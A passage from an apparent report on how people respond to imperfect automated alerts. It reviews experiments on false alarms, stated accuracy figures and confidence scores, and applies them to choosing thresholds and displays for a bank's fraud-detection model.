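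In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had thirty-two students do a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system. Misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, and hurt overall performance more than misses did. Rice (2009) tested aids that were right between 55 and 100 percent of the time. Both kinds of error lowered both compliance and reliance, but false alarms mostly affected compliance and misses mostly affected reliance. Manzey and colleagues also count a later experiment of Meyer's own, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler), among the results that challenge the full independence of compliance and reliance.

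Both camps accept that false alarms reduce compliance and that misses reduce reliance, so they disagree only about whether each type of error also has the other's effect. The evidence that false alarms also reduce reliance seems strong enough to plan for that effect. One likely reason for it is that people form a single opinion of a system, and false alarms are the errors they see most. An analyst who has stopped trusting the model at A might start checking payments it did not flag, and would have to check about 1,700 of them to find one fraud.

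### Experiments in which reliability made little difference

How people respond to alerts doesn't always depend on how reliable the alerts are. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed licensed drivers short dashcam videos and asked them to spot hazards. In their first experiment, with 46 drivers, every video contained a hazard, and the only errors were missed or badly timed warnings. Drivers located the hazard an average of 289 milliseconds after it began when the beep sounded as the hazard began, and 77 milliseconds after it began when the beep sounded half a second earlier. Song and Wolfe put the gain from an early warning at about 400 milliseconds. Drivers used the beeps, and benefited from them, even though the system gave no warning of one hazard in five.

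The second experiment added false alarms. Only half of the videos contained a hazard, and 48 new drivers heard beeps that were right either 80 or 50 percent of the time. The beeps didn't help either group detect hazards faster or more accurately than they did without any warning. A Bayesian analysis found evidence that the beeps had no effect on detection, which is stronger than failing to find an effect. Drivers did notice the beeps, because they answered sooner on harmless videos when they heard one.

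The 50 percent group was right to ignore the beeps. Half of the videos were dangerous, and the chance of a hazard after a beep was still one half, so the beep carried no information. The result for the other group is more surprising, because a beep there raised the odds of a hazard from even to 4 to 1, far better than anything the bank can offer its analyst. However, the drivers already located hazards with about 93 percent accuracy, which left little room for a warning to help. A tired driver, or one looking at a map, might have gained more.

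Song and Wolfe also cite driving-simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same across false-alarm rates. In others, drivers braked sooner with warnings than without them, even when more than 20 percent were false alarms. In one simulator study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore an oversensitive system suffered less when it missed something.

*Initial Responses to False Positives in AI-Supported Continuous Interactions* (Van Berkel, Opie and colleagues, 2022) describes a colonoscopy experiment in which 21 endoscopists, who inspect the bowel with a camera, moved through 14 ten-second videos and judged a spot in each that the AI appeared to have marked. Six of the spots were polyps and eight were harmless things such as bubbles or mucus. True and false alerts had very similar effects on how the endoscopists moved through the videos. However, the experiment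 tested first reactions, and eight false alarms are too few to show whether people become less responsive over a working week.

### Checking, workload and the number of false alarms

Other experiments by Manzey and colleagues offer the most useful explanation for these differences. In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm against the underlying data, though checking took time from another task. This made them much less likely to ignore alarms. The improvement remained in the third experiment, where checking took more effort, but an additional task did affect it in the fourth. Having the time and attention to check therefore seems to matter more than how much effort each check takes.

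People who can check an alert can do more than obey or ignore it. A pilot with an icing warning and no other evidence has to decide whether to believe it, and false alarms directly affect that decision. The bank's analyst can open the payment record, so for her, complying with an alert means checking it. The main danger at threshold A is that she won't have time for 1,481 checks. A bank that wants the benefits of a low threshold should therefore show the evidence next to each alert and work out how many hours the checks will take.

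The number of false alarms may matter as well as the rate. Song and Wolfe note that the simulator studies that found steady compliance gave drivers eight false alarms or fewer, while their own participants heard at least 20. They suggest that people may tolerate a certain number per session before they stop listening. Their data can't confirm this, because the experiment with false alarms also had fewer hazards and a different task. If they are right, a higher threshold would only delay the problem. The bank's analyst would reach her twentieth false alarm after about 140 payments at A and about 2,000 at B.

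People are also more forgiving of a mistaken alarm when they can see why it went off. Researchers on driving distinguish a false alarm from an *unnecessary* one, such as a warning about a car that brakes ahead but then turns off the road. Song and Wolfe report that unnecessary alarms reduce compliance less than false alarms do, and that drivers rate the systems that give them more favourably. If the same holds for fraud alerts, mistakenly flagging a payment from a customer's first trip abroad does less harm than flagging one from her usual supermarket. The section on obvious false positives covers the effect that a single glaring error can have.

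Finally, people often misjudge how an aid's accuracy compares with their own. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort faulty products with the help of an aid whose advice was right either 90 or 70 percent of the time. They designed the task so that the students' own accuracy would fall between those figures. The students relied too little on the better aid and too much on the worse one. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their use of the better aid but did not reduce their use of the worse one. Low response can therefore come from overconfidence or a lack of feedback rather than from false alarms, and in those cases raising the threshold won't fix it.

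### Evidence from hospitals

*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a test in real work. The systems draw a green box on the live video of a colonoscopy when they detect a possible polyp. On test videos, both found all 80 polyps, but the noisier system raised 3.28 false alarms a minute and the quieter one 1.24. Measured per video frame, their false-positive rates were 3.2 and 0.6 percent. Eight endoscopists in Seoul then examined 3,047 patients between November 2021 and October 2022, using one of the systems or neither. The main outcome was the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

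| | No AI | Quieter system | Noisier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,591 | 693 | 763 |
| Patients with an adenoma found | 44.3% | 50.4% | 43.4% |
| Adenomas found per patient | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Patients with only insignificant tissue removed, among those with any removal | 23.8% | 21.3% | 29.2% |

After adjustment for age, sex and inspection time, endoscopists using the quieter system found adenomas in 17 percent more patients than those using the noisier one (95 percent interval 5 to 30 percent). The noisier system had no clear advantage over endoscopy without AI, and it led to more unnecessary removals.

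Chung and colleagues suggest a cry-wolf effect, in which endoscopists paid less attention to the boxes. That explanation fits the adenoma figures better than the needless removals. If endoscopists had ignored the noisier system's boxes, they would probably have removed about as much harmless tissue as those without AI. They removed more, which suggests that they acted on some of its false alarms. The increase was clearest among the endoscopists who normally found the most adenomas. Distraction could explain both results, but the researchers did not record the response to each box, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

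The study also cannot isolate the effect of the false-positive rate. It was not randomised, and the endoscopists knew which system they were using, although not what the researchers wanted to find out. The systems also differed in other ways. The one with fewer false alarms was trained on 8,756 polyps, compared with 3,121 for the other, and took about twice as long to mark a polyp (1,007 milliseconds compared with 534). Its false alarms were also much shorter. On the test videos, it produced 21 false alarms that lasted more than a tenth of a second, about the time a person needs to notice one, while the other system produced 142. That is nearly seven times as many, although the other system's total number of false alarms was only 2.6 times as high.

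The study also didn't test whether raising the alert threshold would be worthwhile. It compared two systems with the same sensitivity, and the one with fewer false alarms was the better detector. Raising the threshold on the other system would have reduced its false alarms but made it miss more polyps.

Evidence from hospital wards is broader but less specific. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies from 19 countries. Wearable monitors consistently helped staff recognise deterioration earlier, but had mixed effects on length of stay and transfers to intensive care. Nurses also faced alarm overload. Earlier warnings may not have reliably improved outcomes partly because staff ignored alarms, but wards may also have lacked staff to respond or a treatment that would have helped. The review did not assess the quality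 of the studies. It is stronger evidence that alarm overload occurs than that false alarms caused the mixed outcomes.

### Which error users prefer

*How Good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015) surveyed people on how acceptable they would find various systems with different error rates, including a home alarm that texts the owner and one that calls the police. People did not give precision and sensitivity equal weight, and the weights depended on the application. The F1 score doesn't reflect this because it treats the two as equally important. A detector can also be good enough for one product and unacceptable in another, even if its errors are the same. For example, an owner can dismiss a mistaken text message in seconds, but a mistaken police visit is much harder to undo.

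In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019), people used an actual AI assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails. It had two versions with the same accuracy of 50 percent, one that avoided false positives and one that avoided misses. Users thought the version with more false positives was more accurate, and they accepted it more readily. In this setting, a user can ignore a wrong suggestion, but after a miss she has to notice the request and create the meeting herself.

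The same researchers tried three ways of setting expectations before people used the assistant: a display of its accuracy, an explanation with examples of how it recognised a request, and a slider that controlled how readily it made suggestions. Preparing users for an imperfect system in this way increased acceptance.

So users have no general preference between false alarms and misses, and Vicente and Matute found no difference in their experiment. Users seem to dislike whichever error is harder to correct. Accepting a system is also different from responding to its alerts. People may happily keep an email assistant that makes many wrong suggestions, because ignoring them does no harm, but an analyst who ignores fraud alerts will miss frauds.

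### Response rates and the choice between A and B

The bank can now bring response into its choice. Let r(A) and r(B) be the shares of true alerts on which the analyst acts at each threshold. She acts on 95 × r(A) frauds at A and 75 × r(B) at B. B therefore leads to more frauds acted on when

r(A) / r(B) < 75 / 95 = 0.79

If the analyst acts on 90 percent of B's true alerts, she deals with 67.5 frauds. To do as well at A, she would have to act on 71 percent of its true alerts. Judging from the experiments, her response rate could easily fall below that, since precision drops from 43 percent at B to 6.4 percent at A. But if she can check alerts quickly and has time for all of them, her response rate may hardly fall, and A would find up to 20 more frauds.

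This comparison counts only frauds and ignores the cost of wasted checks. The bank can include that cost by converting it to an equivalent number of frauds and subtracting it. Suppose a missed fraud costs 100 times as much as a wasted check. If the analyst checks every alert, A is worth 95 − 13.86 = 81.1 frauds and B is worth 75 − 0.99 = 74.0. If she can't tell true alerts from false ones before checking, each value falls in proportion to her response rate. B then becomes the better choice once her response rate for A falls below 91 percent of her rate for B (74.0 / 81.1), rather than 79 percent. If a missed fraud costs only 20 times as much as a wasted check, B is better even when she checks every alert.

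| Cost of a missed fraud, in wasted checks | B is the better choice when response to A, relative to B, is |
|---|---|
| 20 | any level up to equal response |
| 64 | below about 100% |
| 100 | below 91% |
| 500 | below 81% |
| Wasted checks count for nothing | below 79% |

Limited time has much the same effect as lost trust. If the analyst can check 200 alerts for every 10,000 payments, she can check all 174 at threshold B but only 13.5 percent of those at threshold A. If she took the alerts at A in the order they arrived, she would find about 13 frauds. She could avoid most of this loss by checking the highest-scoring alerts first, because those are the ones she would have received at B.

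### Graded alerts

A graded system uses two or more alert levels to show the user that ranking, which a single threshold hides. The bank could mark the 174 payments above B as urgent and the 1,307 between A and B as low priority. The analyst would then know that about two in five urgent alerts are frauds, compared with only about one in 65 low-priority alerts.

The levels are most useful if each has its own action. At 1.5 percent precision, a $10 check on each alert loses money if catching a fraud saves $200. A cheaper action is worthwhile if it costs less than about $3.10 per false alert (20 × $200 / 1,287). An automatic message asking the customer to confirm the payment might be worthwhile, provided it stops fraud as reliably as a check and doesn't annoy people too much. The analyst doesn't have to see these alerts, so their false alarms can't make her less responsive to the urgent ones.

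If the same person receives both levels of alert, the benefit depends on whether she distinguishes between them. The evidence on this is limited. Song and Wolfe describe a driving-simulator study by Lee, Hoffman and Hayes (2004), in which graded warnings led to fewer inappropriate responses to unnecessary alarms than all-or-nothing warnings did, and drivers trusted them more. In another simulation, by Shariatmadari and colleagues (2025), three warning levels kept drivers' visual attention on the road better than two. Both studies concerned distracted drivers and a vehicle braking ahead, where urgency is easy to see. An analyst might not respond as well to graded alerts about payments that look much alike.

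### Filtering alerts with a second model

Another approach is to keep the low threshold and have a second model remove false alerts before anyone sees them. Language models are attractive for this because they can read the records behind an alert. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this on a simulated computer network of a large company. A detection system combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it. The model closed any alert it judged harmless with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.

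| | False alerts per day | Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 32.7 | | |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Flash-lite with stricter limits | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |

When the two language models were used freely, they removed about 90 percent of the false alerts, but they also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed an attack. Some attacks had triggered several alerts, so closing one did not always hide the attack, but 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks still disappeared from the analysts' queue. Under the stricter limits, the model could close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection system's own risk score was below 0.9. With these limits, six of the attacks that flash-lite had hidden stayed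 in the queue, along with 4.6 more false alerts a day.

The comparison between thresholds A and B also applies to filters. After filtering with Gemini 4, 27 of the 39 detected attacks (69 percent) remained. The filter would lead to more attacks being acted on only if analysts responded to unfiltered alerts less than 69 percent as often as to filtered ones. For flash-lite, the figure is 56 percent. In this simulation, 57 percent of the unfiltered alerts were already right, a level at which participants in Getty and colleagues' study mostly responded quickly. The case for the filter would be stronger at the bank's threshold A, where 94 percent of alerts are false, as long as it didn't close a similar share of the true ones.

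A filter should also work better than simply raising the threshold. Canale's other simulations allow a rough comparison. Limiting the same detection system to ten false alerts a day, down from about 30, reduced the share of attacks it found from 62 to 49 percent, so it still found 79 percent as many as before. Flash-lite with stricter limits kept 72 percent of detected attacks at 7.3 false alerts a day. The simulated conditions differed, and the ten-a-day result was helped by choosing the threshold with knowledge of the right answers. Still, the comparison gives little reason to assume that a language model would reduce false alerts with fewer missed attacks than a higher threshold would.

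The filter did much better in a system that restricted which alerts it could close. Alerts with a high risk score or a rare, severe signal went straight to analysts. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts this way or through similar rules, and only 25 depended on the language model. Gemini 4 cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of those 25, but it lost four attacks on three new simulated networks. Part of the improvement came from better detection before the filter. These are one author's results on simulated data, with far more attacks than a real company would expect, so a bank would need to measure how many attacks the filter loses on its own alerts.

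A bank that filters alerts before an analyst sees them has to look deliberately for missed frauds. The analyst sees fewer false alarms, so the alerts seem more accurate to her even if the filter is discarding real frauds. When the bank samples cases to estimate misses, it should therefore include alerts that the filter closed.

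## Deciding whether to show an accuracy figure

Once the bank has measured its alerts, it has to decide what to tell the analyst. It could pass on the supplier's "86 percent accurate", give her its own precision figure of 5.8 percent, or say nothing and let her find out for herself. The choice matters only if a figure changes what she does. Researchers have tested whether it does by showing people the same model output with different accuracy figures.

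### How much a stated figure changes what people do

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran the largest of these tests in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. In their first experiment, 1,994 people recruited online read descriptions of forty real speed dates. For each date, they predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, then saw the model's answer and could change their own. Some participants got no accuracy figure. Others read that the model had been right on 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of an earlier data set. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. All four models gave the same answers on the forty dates, so any difference between the groups came from the figure alone.

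The most useful measure is how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. Over the first twenty dates, before participants learned how well the model was doing, the stated accuracy explained 6.1 percent of the variation between people in how often they switched (η² = 0.061) and 3.6 percent of the variation in how often their final answers agreed with the model's. Some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, but the bonus had no detectable effect.

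The groups fell into two clusters, with people who read an accuracy figure of 90 or 95 percent following the model more than people who read 60 or 70 percent or saw no figure. So a high figure raised use of the model compared with showing no figure, while one of 60 or 70 percent made little difference.

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) reports a later experiment that used the same speed-dating task with 1,224 people. In the groups whose model was right on 55 percent of the first twenty dates, a stated accuracy of 90 rather than 60 percent raised switching by 5.5 percentage points before feedback. This increase was modest, given that the stated error rate was 10 percent instead of 40.

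Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, gave some users a false accuracy figure. Participants judged whether pictures showed real people or computer-generated faces, with an AI's verdict above each picture. One AI was right 60 percent of the time and the other 90 percent. For each AI, one group of 50 people read its true accuracy figure and another group of 50 read the other AI's figure.

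| AI's real accuracy | Figure shown | Agreement with the AI | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 60% | 90% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | 60% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.4% | 65.2% |

People agreed with both AIs 3 to 4 percentage points more often when the accuracy figure was higher. This fits the speed-dating experiments, but each gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. In the last row, people who knew that the AI was right nine times in ten still agreed with it on only about two thirds of the pictures. They would have scored 90 percent instead of 65 if they had copied its answers.

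### When users have seen the model at work

After the first twenty dates, Yin and colleagues showed each participant how accurate the model and the participant had been so far. The model had been right 80 percent of the time in every group. On the remaining dates, the stated figure explained 1.4 percent of the variation in switching, down from 6.1 percent, and 0.7 percent of the variation in agreement. Both effects were still statistically reliable, but two stated figures had to be further apart than before to produce a detectable difference in switching.

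A stated accuracy figure has less effect after people see the model perform poorly, but the effect doesn't necessarily disappear. In a second experiment, with 757 people, Yin and colleagues compared stated accuracies of 60 and 90 percent when the model's observed accuracy in the first half was either 55 or 100 percent. When it was 100 percent, people who had read the 90 percent figure still switched more often than those who had read 60 percent. When it was 55 percent, there was no detectable difference between the two groups. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, widened the gap in stated accuracy to 50 against 90 percent, and the figure then had an effect even when observed accuracy was 55 percent.

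Rechkemmer and Yin varied stated accuracy (60 or 90 percent), observed accuracy (55 or 95 percent) and the model's confidence scores in the same study, so the effects can be compared directly. They report each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column below converts d into the chance that a randomly chosen person from the "high" group switches more than one from the "low" group, assuming bell-shaped distributions. If the factor had no effect, the chance would be 50 percent.

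| Factor, after feedback | Effect on switching (d) | 95% interval | Chance that the "high" person switches more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy, 95% rather than 55% | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.88 | 70% |
| Stated accuracy, 90% rather than 60% | 0.19 | 0.08 to 0.31 | 55% |
| Confidence scores, high rather than low | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 | 51% |

Observed accuracy had about four times the effect of stated accuracy, though it also covered a wider range (40 points against 30). In the supplement to their study, Rechkemmer and Yin report that observed accuracy explained 12.6 percent of the variation and stated accuracy explained 0.9 percent. A higher stated accuracy led people to follow the model more only if the model then did well.

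In the first speed-dating experiment, agreement with the model rose after feedback in all ten groups, even among people who had read that it was 95 percent accurate and then saw it score 80 percent. Yin and colleagues think that people compared the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model, so the feedback gave nearly everyone a reason to use it more. To test this explanation, the researchers looked at people who had read 60 percent and whose own score fell between that and the model's 80. If these people had compared themselves with the stated figure, they should have used the model less, but they switched to its answer 11 to 15 percentage points more often.

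The second experiment had one exception. Among people who had read that the model was 90 percent accurate and then saw it score 55 percent, even those who had scored below 55 percent themselves did not use it more afterwards. Falling far short of the stated accuracy may cancel the benefit of outperforming the user. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the changes in that group were too small to distinguish from zero.

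Participants who saw the model get 11 of the 20 cases in the first half right (55 percent) were justified in discounting a stated accuracy of 90 percent. The 95 percent Wilson interval for the model's accuracy is then 34 to 74 percent, so the claim of 90 percent is no longer credible for these cases. But many participants probably read too much into a first half with 16 right (80 percent). The interval then is 58 to 92 percent, which fits a stated figure of 60 percent about as well as one of 90, so someone who had read 90 percent had little reason to change her mind.

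In these experiments people learned the model's accuracy from a summary, but Boyd and colleagues argue that users can sense it without one. Some of their participants saw neither an accuracy figure nor the right answers, yet they agreed more often with more accurate versions of the AI, on 63 percent of pictures when it was 90 percent accurate, 56 percent when it was 60 percent accurate, and 48 percent when it was 10 percent accurate. Much of this pattern would appear even if people ignored the AI, because participants working alone got about 56.5 percent of faces right, and people who are usually right will agree more often with an AI that is usually right. If their errors were independent of the AI's, people who ignored it would agree with the three versions 55, 51 and 45 percent of the time. The remaining few points may reflect some sense of the AI's quality, but agreement alone can't show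 it. Switching is a better measure because it counts only cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI.

### Confidence scores beside the accuracy figure

Although a confidence score ought to be more useful than an accuracy figure to someone deciding about a single case, because it concerns one output rather than the model in general, higher scores had no reliable effect on whether people followed the predictions in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, either before or after feedback. Higher scores did make people think that individual predictions were more likely to be right, by about 7 points in the groups with the weaker model.

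The researchers suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also suggest that belief may have to pass some threshold before it changes an action. That would fit the cost rule for alerts, because an analyst who already thinks an alert is worth checking won't act differently if they become more confident in it.

The experiment's design offers a simpler explanation. Each participant saw either only scores between 0.5 and 0.8 or only scores between 0.8 and 1, so they had little chance to use the scores for their main purpose, which is to tell a strong prediction from a weak one.

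Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, did show each person the full range. Their 373 participants each read ten statements, such as an account of a car accident, and judged whether the writer was lying. A fictitious AI first gave its opinion on a slider from certain lie to certain truth, and participants then answered on a similar slider. Half learned that the AI was 54 percent accurate and half that it was 89 percent accurate. Its verdicts were right about as often as stated.

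As in the earlier work, people stayed closer to the more accurate AI. When it classified a statement as a lie, participants placed their own answer 17 points nearer to "truth" than the AI's on a 100-point scale, compared with 22 points for the less accurate AI. Their answers differed much less from the AI's when either AI classified a statement as true. The more confident the AI was, the further people's answers were from its own, especially when it classified a statement as a lie. Loconte and colleagues had expected people to stay closest to the 89 percent AI when it was most confident.

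The study's title calls this rejection, but the response appears milder in the published averages. The table below adds participants' average deviation to the midpoint of each confidence band. The scale runs from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly the truth).

| AI's confidence that the statement is a lie | AI's score | Average answer, 54% AI | Average answer, 89% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | 45 | 51 | 53 |
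| Poorly confident | 36 | 51 | 47 |
| Moderately confident | 26 | 47 | 40 |
| Confident | 16 | 43 | 41 |
| Very confident | 5 | 45 | 31 |

With the 89 percent AI, answers moved from 53 to 31 as its accusations became more confident. People moved part of the way towards the AI's score, as they would if they averaged it with their own opinion. If someone starts at 60 and gives the AI's score half the weight, she ends at 52.5 when that score is 45 and at 32.5 when it is 5. Her distance from the AI's score is larger in the second case, 27.5 points rather than 7.5, even though she moved further towards it. A line fitted to the averages for all ten confidence bands, with true and false verdicts combined, gives the AI's score a weight of about 0.56 for the 89 percent AI and 0.37 for the 54 percent one. On this reading, the stated accuracy worked as it should, by changing how much weight people gave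 the advice. People came closest to rejecting the advice in the last two rows for the weaker AI, where answers moved slightly back towards "truth".

Averaging also helps to test the explanations Loconte and colleagues offer, the first of which is that people overestimate their own skill at spotting lies. Participants who thought they had outperformed the AI deviated from it more (a rank correlation of 0.34). Even the group with the 89 percent AI rated their own performance slightly above the AI's on average, although laypeople usually detect lies at close to chance. This explanation fits averaging well, because people who think highly of their own judgement would give the AI less weight. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so those who had often disagreed with the AI may have rated themselves highly to be consistent with those choices.

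The second explanation is that people assume honesty by default and hesitate to accuse anyone. That fits the finding that people deviated much more from accusations than from verdicts of truth. But it doesn't explain why they also pulled confident verdicts of truth back towards "lie", as averaging predicts. The experiment also didn't test how the consequences of a false accusation affect people's judgments, because nothing happened to the writers and participants earned nothing for being right.

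The caution wasn't necessarily a mistake either, because the researchers assigned the confidence levels at random. A high-confidence verdict was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. The mistake was to go against the AI so often, at any level of confidence, when it was right 89 percent of the time.

### What people assume when they see no figure

If the bank shows no figure, the analyst will still have some idea of how good the model is. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) measured people's expectations of an AI's accuracy in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. They gave 545 people transcripts from a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was honest, saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. Depending on the group, the AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts,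 and half of the participants learned how many.

People who weren't told the AI's accuracy expected it to be right on about three transcripts out of five, whichever version they had. That was correct for the 60 percent accurate AI but far too high for the 20 percent one. Disclosing the accuracy cut switching from 22 to 14 percent of transcripts for the 20 percent AI and from 24 to 17 percent for the 40 percent AI. Switching barely changed for the 60 percent AI (25 against 23 percent), because people already expected that accuracy.

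A stated figure therefore corrects people's assumption about the model's accuracy, and its effect depends on how far off that assumption was. This agrees with the first speed-dating experiment, in which people who saw no figure behaved like those who saw a figure of 60 or 70 percent. The two tasks differ, since random guessing is right a third of the time in one and half the time in the other. People's assumptions were also measured in 2024 or earlier, and those who now use much stronger AI systems may expect higher accuracy. Still, an analyst who sees no figure is unlikely to guess that only one alert in seventeen is right.

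People may also not take a stated percentage at face value. Prospect theory, an account of risky choice by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes this with a probability-weighting function, a curve that turns a stated probability p into the weight it carries in a decision. One common form is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, people use the number as it stands. When γ is below 1, they give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. With an illustrative value of 0.75, a stated 86 percent gets a weight of about 77 percent, and the bank's 5.8 percent precision gets about 11 percent, which would make the analyst more willing to check alerts than the true figure warrants. But none of the experiments above estimated γ, and a curve meant for choices between gambles with stated odds may not describe an analyst who sees the outcomes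 of real alerts every day.

### More agreement and better decisions

Most of these experiments measure trust by how often people follow the model. But following it more often helps only if the model is better than the user on the cases where they disagree.

The first half of Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment shows the difference. Working alone, participants got 53.6 percent of those dates right. The model got 55 percent right in some groups and 95 percent in others. Before feedback, participants in both cases switched to the model's answer more often when the stated accuracy was higher. If people's errors were independent of the model's, a switch would be right about 51 percent of the time with the 55 percent model and about 94 percent of the time with the 95 percent model. The same stated figure could therefore prompt switches that were nearly worthless or almost always right, and users couldn't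 tell which until they saw the results.

Bhattacharya and colleagues measured decisions as well as switching:

| AI right | Participants alone | Final accuracy, quality hidden | Final accuracy, quality disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 41% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 37% | 48% | 46% |

Across all three versions, disclosing the AI's quality made no detectable difference to final accuracy, which was 37 percent with it hidden and 38 percent with it disclosed. Bhattacharya and colleagues emphasise that the worst AI made people less accurate than they were on their own when its quality was hidden, and that disclosure prevented this. But final accuracy in the two groups was 26 and 25 percent, and the benefit appears only when each group is compared with its own starting accuracy. The 6-point gap for the middle version is more encouraging, but with about 450 answers in each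 group it could be chance.

This was close to an ideal test of disclosure because the accuracy figure described the same five transcripts the participant saw, whereas a supplier's figure comes from other data. Even so, some people kept switching to the answers of an AI they knew was right one time in five, which is worse than random guessing. With the best version of the AI, copying every answer would have given 60 percent accuracy, well above what either group achieved.

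Users seem to lack an accuracy figure for themselves as much as one for the model. In the game-show experiment, participants with the best AI were about 60 percent confident in their own guesses but right about 37 percent of the time. People who think they are right as often as a 60 percent accurate AI have no reason to switch to its answers. Participants in Loconte and colleagues' lie-detection experiment made the same error on a larger scale. Their answers had an AUROC of 0.76, although the AI that helped them scored 0.90 alone. With the 54 percent AI, they scored 0.57 and the AI scored 0.54, a difference too small to show that people improved on the AI.

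As a remedy, Yin and colleagues suggest having people make some predictions before they use the model, so that they learn how good they are at the task. Their results support this, since people used the model more after seeing their own score beside the model's. The game-show experiment suggests that showing the model's accuracy alone has less effect.

### From balanced tasks to rare events

None of these experiments involved a rare event. Half of the statements in the lie-detection task were lies, and two thirds of the faces were computer-generated. In tasks like these, overall accuracy is a fair guide to how often a verdict will be correct, so people are right to follow an AI more when its stated accuracy is high.

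The bank's analyst would take "86 percent accurate" to mean that an alert is probably a fraud, when the chance is 5.8 percent. There is a 74 percent chance that her first five alerts are all false. If each alert had an 86 percent chance of being right, five false ones in a row would happen about once in 19,000 tries. By the end of her first morning, she would have good reason to think that the supplier had misled her or that the model was broken, although it was working as described.

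It is less clear what the analyst would do next. The widest gap between stated and observed accuracy in the experiments was 90 to 55 percent, and hers is 86 to about 6. The finding that observed accuracy outweighs stated accuracy probably still applies, since the evidence she sees is so one-sided. It is harder to say whether an inflated figure leaves people less responsive than no figure. In the third speed-dating experiment, people who were told the model was 90 percent accurate and then saw 55 percent accuracy still followed it more than those who were told 50 percent and saw 55. So there is no good evidence that overstating accuracy makes people follow a model less, at least over twenty further predictions. The stronger objection to the 86 percent figure is that it doesn't measure what the analyst wants to know.

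An analyst would also judge the model by a different standard. In the speed-dating task, people compared the model with their own unaided guesses, and the model usually did better. An analyst who has just opened a payment record and established that the payment is genuine will feel that she is far better than the model. That comparison is unfair, because she had the record and the time to read it. The alerts should be compared with payments picked at random, of which only 1 in 100 is fraudulent. A payment flagged by the model is nearly six times as likely to be fraudulent.

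Second, the experiments reported accuracy over all cases, whereas the analyst mostly sees alerts. She learns within minutes whether an alert was right, but she may never learn whether an unflagged payment was fraudulent. Stated accuracy has its greatest effect before people get feedback, so a figure for accuracy on unflagged payments could influence her for much longer than a figure for accuracy on alerts.

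The lie-detection results may also partly apply here. People resisted accusations more than they resisted verdicts of truth, even when half of the statements were lies. If an alert calls for the analyst to freeze a customer's account, she may hesitate in the same way. This reluctance should matter less if she only has to check the record quietly, because that accuses nobody.

### What the bank should show

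There is a reasonable case for showing some figure. Without one, people rely on their own assumptions about accuracy, which can be badly wrong. In the game-show experiment, disclosing accuracy reduced the use of AIs that deserved little use. A figure might also keep people from giving up on a good model after an unlucky start. Suppose the bank uses the stronger model at threshold B, where 43 percent of alerts are right. About one new analyst in eight will find at most two frauds among her first ten alerts. Knowing the figure gives her a reason to keep acting on the alerts. It may not help much, though, because people tend to give more weight to what they see for themselves than to what they have read.

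The case against showing a figure is strongest for overall accuracy. When the events are rare, overall accuracy overstates how often alerts are right, and a high figure makes people follow the model whether it is weak or strong. It also gives managers an impression of the system that doesn't match the experience of the staff who use it. The bank should leave "86 percent accurate" off the analyst's screen, even though it is true.

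Precision is the better figure, but showing it also carries a risk. In the game-show experiment, people used the AI less when they learned that it was right 20 percent of the time, and they were correct to do so, because they did better alone. The analyst might react the same way to "6 percent of alerts are frauds", but that would be a mistake, since a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above 4.8 percent. None of these experiments tested advice that is usually wrong but still worth acting on. The bank therefore can't assume that the analyst will respond correctly to an honest precision figure alone. It should also give her the reason for checking, which is that one caught fraud pays for twenty wasted checks.

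The figure should come from the bank's own recent alerts. If the bank hasn't measured them yet, telling the analyst that most alerts will be false is better than giving her the supplier's figure. She also needs a separate figure for unflagged payments, of which about 1 in 600 is a fraud. Otherwise, after a morning of false alarms, she may conclude that the model is wrong just as often about the payments it doesn't flag, and start spending time checking payments it was right not to flag.

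## Preparing users for an obvious false positive

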